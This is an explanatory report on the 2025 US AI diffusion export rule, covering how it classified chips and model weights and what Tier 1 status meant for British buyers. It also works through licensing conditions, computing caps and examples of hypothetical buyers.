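# Britain's Tier 1 status under the 2025 US AI diffusion rule and its rescission

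## US export controls on AI chips before 2025 and Britain's place in them

The AI diffusion rule was a US regulation of January 2025 that set licensing terms for exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to every country. The outgoing Biden administration issued it, under the formal title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", a week before leaving office. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), buyers in 18 foreign places could obtain unlimited quantities of these chips unless they were headquartered somewhere less favoured. Britain was one of the 18, which became known as Tier 1. Most other countries faced a cap, and those under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of refusal. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era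 AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and that the official in charge of export controls told staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repealed most of it with effect from 19 November 2026.

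The value of Tier 1 status to Britain depends on what British buyers could do before it existed, under the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. Those controls were based on older export rules.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that Commerce alone investigates violations of the EAR and enforces them. The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A British company that resells a controlled server to another British company may therefore need US permission.

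Every controlled item has a classification number. AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to several older entries, such as the one for encryption equipment, to cover products in those entries that contain a 3A090-class chip. Each entry also gives the reason for control (for AI chips, "regional stability") and the destinations where it applies. The exporter does not need a license if the destination is not among them and neither the buyer nor the intended use triggers a separate requirement.

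Where a licence requirement applies, the exporter may still be able to avoid an application by using a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, dates from 2023 and allows some sales to China after advance notice to BIS. It covers powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as a weaker class of data-centre chips.

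An exporter without a licence exception must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which publishes its policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS will usually grant the licence unless there is a problem with the deal, while under a presumption of denial it will usually refuse. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

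The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that the country groups mainly determine whether a licence exception is available. In the AI chip controls, they also determine where a licence is required. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules always refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5". Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and partners, with the closest in A:5. A country can be in both an A group and a D group. Israel, for example, is in A:6 and D:4, and for AI chips the A listing takes precedence.

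### Chips made in Taiwan, buyers owned in China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is a Californian company, but its most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a data centre in London without entering the United States. US law can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item passes two tests.

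Under the first test, the chip must be of a controlled type, such as 3A090. It must also be either the direct product of certain US technology or software, or made in a factory that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Almost every advanced chip meets this test. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), most advanced chips, wherever they are made, still depend on some US software or technology, or on items produced with them. The firm doubts that BIS can enforce such rules abroad as fast as it writes them.

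The second test, the chip's destination, therefore decides nearly every case. The 2022 version covered China and Macau. The 2023 version covered countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, plus any place in the world if the chip was for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A chip from Taiwan bound for a British-owned company in London met neither condition, so this rule did not cover it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) changed the wording to "any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 repeal of that rule left this extension in place. However, many goods that are subject to the EAR do not need a licence.

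The rule mentions headquarters because, if only the delivery address counted, a Chinese cloud company could open a subsidiary in a friendly country, fill a data centre there with Nvidia chips and train its models over the internet. BIS gave this reason when it closed the gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send an AI chip anywhere, expressly including the A:5 and A:6 countries, if it knew that the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. An exporter could therefore send a chip to one data centre in west London without a licence, but need one to send the same chip to a neighbouring data centre with a parent in Beijing.

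That duty is still law. The diffusion rule had moved it to a different section of the EAR, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that companies asked whether it had ended when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that the duty still applies, wherever the subsidiary is located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

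### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, and later to set caps on whole countries, BIS needed a single number for computing power. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the figure on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. In BIS's example, a chip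 that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800 in either case.

If different bit lengths give different totals, the highest total counts. The rate must be the one for dense arithmetic, which excludes the speed-up a chip gets from skipping multiplications by zero, known as sparsity.

The second convention matters for Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of the period. The datasheet from NVIDIA gives the main version, called SXM, a rate of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. A footnote to an earlier edition from NVIDIA (2024) explains that figures so marked assume sparsity and are half as large without it. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate leads to the same total, while the 64-bit rate of 67 trillion comes to only 4,288 and so drops out. In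 round numbers an H100 has a TPP of 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 in the BIS example. (The slower plug-in card that Nvidia sells under the same name comes to about 12,100.)

Later sections convert caps into H100 equivalents, counting each H100 as 15,800 TPP. TPP does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how fast a cluster can train a model.

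### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS issued the first controls aimed at AI chips on 7 October 2022. They created the 3A090 and 4A090 entries and required a licence to send such items to China or Macau, but not to other countries. BIS also introduced new restrictions on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It said the controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and argued that models trained on these chips could help improve weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

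The 2022 definition of a controlled chip depended on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, so a powerful chip with slower connections could fall outside it. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and added performance density, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with more modern types of transistor. The upper class, 3A090.a, covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 was well within this class. A lower class, 3A090.b, covered a band beneath it. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

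The larger change in 2023 was the extension of the licence requirement beyond China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Applications for most of the newly covered countries carried a presumption of approval, so Washington could review each sale but had little intention of blocking it. The presumption was denial if the chips were going to Macau or a D:5 country, or if the buyer's ultimate parent was in one of those places.

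In October 2024, BIS also created an authorisation for data centres abroad, which allowed those BIS had vetted in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. It was useful only for shipments that would otherwise have needed a licence.

### What this meant for a British buyer

*Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's official table of country groups, lists Britain in columns A:1 to A:5. The first four record membership of the international arrangements on conventional arms and dual-use goods, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supply. Britain appears in none of the D columns, so the destination-based licence requirement for AI chips never applied to it, in either its 2022 or 2023 form. Gibson Dunn's January 2025 table of licensing terms supports this. It marks the 3A090.b chips, for which the diffusion rule kept the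 earlier geographic scope, as "not restricted" for the Tier 1 countries.

A British-owned company could thus order any number of H100s without a licence under the chip controls. Sales to companies with a parent in China or another D:5 country still required a licence, and the general prohibitions in the EAR on sales for purposes such as weapons programmes still applied.

The controls may still have discouraged some lawful sales to British customers. One company or trade body that commented on the 2022 controls told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow them, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS rejected the first claim but simplified the chip definition anyway. It is unknown how often sellers turned away British customers for this reason. The effect cannot have been large for buyers dealing directly with Nvidia or the big server makers, which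 employ such specialists.

No provision of the chip controls singled Britain out for favourable treatment. British companies could buy the chips without a licence because Britain, like most of the world, was not on a list of countries of concern. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which were also in A:5, had the same freedom, as did Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which were not. A British company ordering H100s in December 2024 therefore faced the same rules as a Polish or Brazilian one. When the worldwide licence requirement arrived the following month, Tier 1 status could not make access at home any easier for British companies than it already was, but it could spare them most of the new restrictions on Polish and Brazilian companies.

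## What the January 2025 rule required of every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), started from a worldwide licence requirement for exports of the more powerful class of chips, 3A090.a, and of any computer or circuit board containing them. An H100 bound for London now needed US permission, as one bound for Riyadh had since 2023. BIS left the weaker 3A090.b chips under the 2023 rules.

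BIS then used licence exceptions and a published review policy to lift most of the burden from buyers it considered low-risk. A buyer's access depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered.

### Three groups of countries

For China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies with a parent in any of them, BIS kept the presumption of denial.

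At the other extreme, BIS listed 19 destinations in paragraph (a) of a new supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR. These were the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could generally buy chips there without a licence application, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), once they certified that they would keep to its conditions. If the exception did not cover a sale, the exporter could apply for a licence with a presumption of approval.

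The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, said, "No restrictions apply to chip sales to 18 key allies and partners." This was legally too strong, because the licence requirement did apply to these countries and the exception from it had conditions. BIS described the effect on them as "minimal changes".

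All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, could buy chips up to a limit. *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, puts the number of these countries at about 120.

The rule's preamble and licensing provisions do not use the names "Tier 1" and "Tier 2". BIS instead referred to "destinations listed in paragraph (a)" and titled the supplement "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries". The amended control-list entry for digital computers uses the word "tier" only in the phrase "Computer Tier 3", which is part of an unrelated reporting duty.

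### How BIS chose the 18

BIS published two criteria for Tier 1 destinations. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the destination had to have an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS repeated the criteria later in the preamble to justify its treatment of AI models, but it changed the second so that firms were to use the models for activities with significant economic benefits.

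BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against these criteria, a qualifying threshold, or a procedure for joining the list. The criteria also do little to explain why some countries were left off. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in group A:5 with Britain, so weak export controls are an unlikely reason for their exclusion. The remaining explanations are the ecosystem criterion, which is vague enough to justify almost any selection, or considerations that BIS did not publish.

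### What Tier 2 buyers could obtain

A buyer in a Tier 2 country had several routes to advanced chips, each with its own limit. BIS stated the limits only in TPP, so the table converts them to H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counted towards the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No, by implication |
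| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | about 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | from 633 million per company per country in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000 to 320,000 | No |

The small-order exception, formally Low Processing Performance, was meant for universities, hospitals, ordinary businesses and other buyers whose orders were far too small for training a leading model. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was still within its annual limit, and the seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Shipments of roughly 200 H100s required advance notice to BIS. The rule's operative text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's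 *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defines the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

Anyone wanting more needed a licence, and licences drew on the country allocation. BIS would presume approval until the total licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. This limit covered all three years and was the same for every country. Because BIS counted computing power rather than chips, a newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would have used up the allocation twice as fast. To prevent speculative claims, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited the licence to one year instead of the usual four. It promised to publish running totals and to review the limits each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense,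 but it set no figures beyond 2027.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS would then add the country to paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5, which was empty when the rule came out. An exporter could start the process by naming the relevant foreign officials in its licence application.

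The largest quantities were available to companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved as national validated end users. Each company had a separate limit in each country. Measured in H100s, that limit started at 40,000 and was to rise by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until it reached 320,000. Three approved companies could therefore have installed about 960,000 H100s in one country by 2027, about 19 times the basic country allocation. These round numbers suggest that BIS planned in H100s and converted the result into total processing performance. BIS said the limits would keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

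In return, BIS asked for a great deal. An approved company had to:

- meet the security standard known as FedRAMP High, which US agencies use for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year;
- build server areas without windows, and guard the site with round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- vet staff for past work for the governments, armed forces or intelligence services of D:5 countries;
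- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries;
- report its chips and its current customers to BIS twice a year;
- show how it could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

The rule was inconsistent about whether the company's government also had to reach an arrangement with Washington. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances before approving a company, but another made an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility.

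Tier 1 companies could apply for a broader status, universal validated end user (UVEU), and use it to build data centres in Tier 2 countries.

### Shipments outside the country allocation

BIS excluded three groups of chips from the country allocation: those going to national validated end users, those exported before 2025, and those shipped under the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception. That exception protected supply chains by letting private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train models on them. Chips that broke, went missing or left the country also stopped counting toward the total.

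The rule is less explicit about whether small orders counted towards the allocation. The binding text, as AGORA reproduces it, measures progress towards the allocation by adding up the TPP "licensed to each destination". On that reading, small orders did not count, because they needed no licence. But BIS wrote more loosely in the preamble that "exports and reexports" would count from the day the rule took effect.

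BIS also widened an older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, from certain countries of concern to everywhere outside the D:5 group and Macau. The exception covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as high-end gaming graphics cards. Exporters could send any number of these chips to Tier 2 buyers.

### The control on model weights

A company that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model might instead obtain one someone else has trained. The rule therefore created the first US export control on model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations.

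BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability because research had found that, for a given model design, more computation generally means better performance. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already in use around the world and also available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

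A technical note explained how to count. In the simple case of a single layer with N weights, each item of training data costs 2N operations when the model processes it, and another 4N when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes:

operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion items of data. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, and in some cases so did the computation behind synthetic data, which is data generated by another AI model. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it, so a developer could not stay under 10²⁶ by having a large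 closed model teach a smaller one.

A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months and trained a model above it. This assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is plausible. At the same rate, one year's small-order allowance of 1,700 H100s would have needed nearly five years to reach the threshold. BIS described the country allocation as enough for any model short of the frontier. It was counting on the frontier to move, as it expected developers to build clusters "many times larger" by the end of the decade.

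*Published models.* The control did not apply to models whose developers had published the weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks. A user could also retrain a published model without bringing it under the control, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (In the preamble BIS gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, apparently a slip, since a quarter of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

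The benchmark figure also moved the threshold for closed models. It was the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a range of common tests. A closed model came under the control only if its training had used at least that many operations as well as at least 10²⁶:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the benchmark figure

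In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed threshold applied. If a developer had later released an open model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold for closed models would have risen to 3 × 10²⁶ without any new regulation. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download for free. The threshold could not fall again, because BIS specified that more efficient training methods should not lower the benchmark figure. An exporter could rely on official guidance to decide whether its model was exempt, or ask BIS to classify it.

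BIS required a licence to send controlled model weights to any country. The AIA exception allowed transfers without one to companies based in Tier 1, including to their facilities in Tier 2 countries if those facilities met the security standards. Licence applications for companies based anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. BIS said it was stricter with weights than with chips because weights are easy to copy and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. The restriction covered only possession of the weights, so customers in Tier 2 countries could still use the same models over the internet.

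BIS also used a new foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over the weights of any sufficiently large closed model trained abroad on controlled chips, even if no American had worked on it. A laboratory in London or Tokyo that trained such a model on H100s would have needed US permission, or a licence exception, to send the weights to another country.

### The officials' reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified worldwide licensing mainly by the risk of diversion. It cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Since 2023 such purchases had already required a licence if the seller knew who the parent was. Worldwide licensing would give BIS information about where chips went, who owned them and what they were for, including in the many countries where exports had not previously needed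 a licence.

BIS regulated remote access, in which a customer rents distant chips over the internet, mostly by placing conditions on chip buyers. A Tier 1 buyer had to certify that it would not rent its chips to companies based outside Tier 1 for training a model above the 4E091 threshold. Validated end users accepted a similar ban. BIS also added a warning sign for cloud companies to its official guidance. If a customer with a parent outside Tier 1 wanted help training such a model, the provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. A provider that ignored this warning sign might be aiding a violation. Renting chips to run a finished model remained lawful.

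Both concerns reflected BIS's judgement that the largest clusters for frontier training should be in countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse, and that the strongest American models should leave the United States only under strict security. BIS saw some risk even in sales to a vetted buyer in an allied country with good export controls. It accepted that risk partly because foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would not, and partly because American developers might need to build abroad.

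BIS wrote that the Tier 2 country allocations would also encourage companies to meet the conditions for validated status. A company that accepted American security rules could have 320,000 H100s for itself by 2027, while companies that did not would share 50,000 with the rest of their country.

In public, officials also made a commercial argument. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rule would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries (Stoddart, 2025, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*). The White House considered it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (Gonzalez, 2025, Compliance Week). The limits worked somewhat against that aim, because a Tier 2 buyer that had reached its limit would have to look for chips elsewhere.

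### When the duties began

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and was published on 15 January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. Shipments already on their way to a port on 15 May could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

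Applicants for validated status had longer, until 15 January 2026, to meet the most demanding security standards, which covered data centres, the protection of AI systems and staff vetting. They could therefore win approval in 2025 by promising to meet those standards by the deadline.

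## What Tier 1 status gave Britain and the conditions attached

Under the January 2025 rule, a British company could still buy any number of advanced AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, described Tier 1 countries as keeping "essentially unrestricted access", which is accurate for quantity. But the licence exception that allowed these purchases, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), set conditions on what the buyer did with the chips afterwards.

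### Buying chips under AIA

eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the full terms. A buyer qualified if it was in a Tier 1 destination and neither it nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside Tier 1. A London company with an American, Japanese or German owner therefore passed, while one with a Swiss or Indian owner failed. Nothing in the text protected existing customers, so a British start-up that accepted a takeover by a Swiss group would have lost the exception for its next order.

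On 16 January 2025, the day after the rule was published, BIS added a condition that chips come from an "approved or authorized" designer. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a designer counted as authorised until 13 April 2026 if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, had no parent in China or another D:5 country, and agreed to give certain information to the factory that made its chips. To stay authorised after that date, it had to apply to BIS for approval. British designers could qualify because Britain is in both A:1 and A:5.

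The seller had to tell the buyer the classification number of each item. Before the first shipment, it also had to obtain a signed certificate from the buyer, meaning the company or institution that would own the chips. The buyer promised:

- not to pass the chips to any user or use that part 744 of the EAR prohibits, such as a weapons programme;
- not to transfer them, without permission from BIS, to anyone located outside Tier 1 or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there;
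- not to rent them to such a customer, without permission, for training a model above the 4E091 threshold.

The promise on transfers covered more than resale. A British company could not move its own chips to a subsidiary in Warsaw, because Poland was outside Tier 1. The certificate had no expiry date, so the promise still applied when the buyer sold its old hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worded the promise about renting out computing power in two ways. In the preamble, it described the promise as covering access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which could have stopped a British cloud company from renting a large cluster to a Swiss bank for any purpose. The certificate covers only access "for training" such a model. The certificate's wording would have prevailed because it is in the regulation itself, so the Swiss bank could have rented the cluster for other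 work.

A buyer signed the certificate once. After that, the seller only had to state, on paper or by email, that each shipment relied on AIA. Exporters in the United States also had to enter a new code in their electronic export filings, which the US Census Bureau announced in *New BIS License Types C73* (2025).

Sellers had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's cumulative TPP reached 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS did not explain how to calculate that total. The small-order exception counted purchases from all sellers in a calendar year, but for AIA, BIS specified neither a period nor whether purchases from other sellers counted. A cautious seller would probably have sent the certificate early. Reaching the threshold only triggered a report, and BIS set no cap on Britain or any British buyer.

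### Building abroad as a universal validated end user

AIA did not cover chips for a British company's data centres in Tier 2 countries. To send chips there, the company could apply to become a universal validated end user (UVEU), a status open only to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1. One UVEU approval covered every country except Macau and the D:5 group, whereas a national validated end user needed a separate approval for each country. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company ran them, that company needed the status too.

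Even with universal approval, a company had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 180 days' notice before any chips went to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before it moved chips from one country to another. In its published conditions for validated end users, BIS also kept the right to require a licence for such transfers and to add conditions before a company entered a new country.

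BIS also limited where a UVEU could put its computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside Tier 1;
- for US companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

It measured these shares in TPP and counted every 3A090.a-class chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. What a company could build in Tier 2 countries therefore depended on what it already had in Tier 1. If it had *H* H100s in Tier 1 and none elsewhere, it could add:

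all Tier 2 countries together: *H* × 25/75, or one third of *H*

a single Tier 2 country, with no others: *H* × 7/93, or about 7.5 per cent of *H*

UVEU status was useful mainly to very large cloud companies. A British company with 60,000 H100s at home could have added 20,000 in Tier 2 countries, but only if it spread them over at least four. In a single country, it could have added about 4,500. A company with 10,000 H100s at home could have added only about 750 in one country, fewer than the 1,700 a year it could have sent there without vetting under the small-order exception.

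The 50 per cent limit on chips abroad made no exception for Tier 1 countries, so a chip that an American company installed in London counted towards the limit just as one in São Paulo did. However, the limit applied only to companies with UVEU status. An American company that built only in Tier 1 countries could rely on AIA and put any proportion of its chips in Britain. If it also wanted large sites in Tier 2 countries and became a UVEU to get them, the limit covered its British sites too.

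A British UVEU would also have accepted considerable American supervision at home. The conditions that AGORA reproduces required the company to follow US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology as if it were American, and to report nearly all shareholders and lenders based in D:5 countries. Twice a year it had to report to BIS on its chips, including those in Britain, and BIS could inspect its records on site. Most of these duties extended to parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not confine them to a separate foreign division.

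### Model weights

A British company could receive a controlled model's weights under AIA without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met the security standards for validated end users. This condition applied in Britain too, because AIA's general permission for Tier 1 locations covered chips but not weights. The company did not have to become a validated end user, and it too had until 15 January 2026 to comply.

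Some standards were specific to AI. The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface through which someone might extract them, directly or indirectly, and limit the rate at which data could leave. If that rate would allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed programming interface.

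For a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the six-month test works out as follows:

2 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is roughly 20,000 words of English a second. A popular chatbot could produce more than that across all its users, so its developer would have needed the reviewed interface.

US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in Tier 1. A London laboratory could therefore let an Indian employee work with controlled model weights, though the waiver did not clearly cover a visiting student.

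#### Weights trained in Britain

The new foreign direct product rule for weights also covered large closed models that British companies trained for themselves on controlled chips. For this purpose, BIS treated a data centre as a factory, its chips and servers as "major components" of the factory, and the trained weights as the product. A laboratory could not avoid the rule by finishing training on uncontrolled hardware.

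A British developer that wanted to transfer such weights therefore needed either a licence or AIA. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers, and it could send a copy to a German company with a secure enough facility. Even with the British government's approval, it would have needed a US licence to give a copy to the Polish health ministry, and BIS would presumptively have refused one.

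The developer could not have given the weights to the Polish ministry alone, but it could have let the ministry use the model over the internet. It could also have published the weights for anyone to download, since published models were exempt.

This part of the rule would have affected few British developers at first, because training a model above the threshold takes a lot of computing power.

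### Four buyers

A British university ordering 2,000 H100s for research would have met the headquarters test and could have used AIA. Its order would have come to 31.6 million TPP, an eighth of the reporting threshold, so the seller would not have had to send the university's certificate to BIS. A Polish university placing the same order would have exceeded the small-order exception's annual limit of 26.9 million TPP and needed a licence for at least part of it.

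The promise about renting would hardly have constrained the British university. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 2,000 H100s would need about four years to train a model above the threshold, so a Brazilian research partner could have used them for any realistic project. The promise about transfers mattered more, because the university would have needed permission from BIS to donate its old chips to that partner.

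An American cloud company could have equipped a site near London with 20,000 H100s under AIA. That number was above the reporting threshold, so BIS would have received the certificate. The company could have rented the chips to British and German customers for any lawful purpose. A Swiss customer could have rented them to run finished models or train smaller ones, but not to train a model above the rule's threshold for models.

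If the company was also a UVEU, it had to keep no more than 50 per cent of its chips abroad. A company with 600,000 H100s in the United States and 400,000 abroad could have added 200,000 in Britain, bringing its total to 1.2 million, half of them abroad. After that, every further chip in Britain would have required another in the United States. The limit would not have affected a company with nine tenths of its chips in the United States.

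A London subsidiary of an Indian company could not use AIA, because its ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. It could import about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, but it had to share that allowance with the rest of the Indian group. It needed a licence to import more, and the regulation was unclear about how BIS would review the application.

BIS presumed approval, without a cap, for exports to a Tier 1 destination or to a company based in one. For exports to any other destination outside the D:5 group and Macau, or to a company whose ultimate parent was based in one, it presumed approval only up to the country allocation. A London subsidiary of an Indian parent therefore fell under both the uncapped policy, because of its address, and the capped one, because of its parent.

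The preamble contains the same conflict. BIS wrote that it would presume approval for end users "headquartered or located" in Tier 1, which includes the London subsidiary. But it then applied the country allocations to end users with an ultimate parent outside Tier 1, which also includes the subsidiary, and made no exception for those located in Tier 1.

The uncapped policy would probably have applied. In the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) headed the capped policy as applying to "all other destinations", which suggests that it did not mean to cap chips going to Britain. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also explained that chips sent under a licence would count against the host country's allocation, and BIS gave no sign that Britain, the host here, had one. Even so, the subsidiary would have had to submit a purchase order and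 wait for a decision on chips that it could have bought without a licence in 2024.

Alternatively, the subsidiary could have applied to be a national validated end user in Britain, with its own limit starting at about 40,000 H100s. Read literally, the rule might also have allowed it to qualify as a UVEU if its headquarters were in London, because BIS required either the headquarters or the ultimate parent to be in Tier 1. But BIS would have counted the parent's chips too, and no more than 7 per cent of the group's computing power could have been in India.

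The rules on model weights were clearer and much worse for the subsidiary. BIS would presumptively refuse a licence for any end user with a parent outside Tier 1, wherever that end user was located. If the subsidiary had trained a closed model above the threshold in London, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to its parent, and it could have expected a refusal.

A British cloud company building in Poland would have faced the opposite conflict between the two licensing policies, because its headquarters fell under the uncapped policy and its site under the capped one. The preamble favoured the company, because BIS there applied the allocations only to end users based outside Tier 1. But the regulation itself also applied them to exports "to or within" Poland, and under the BIS guidance on host countries, the chips would have counted against Poland's allocation. A company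 planning a large site could not safely have assumed it would get licences once that allocation ran out.

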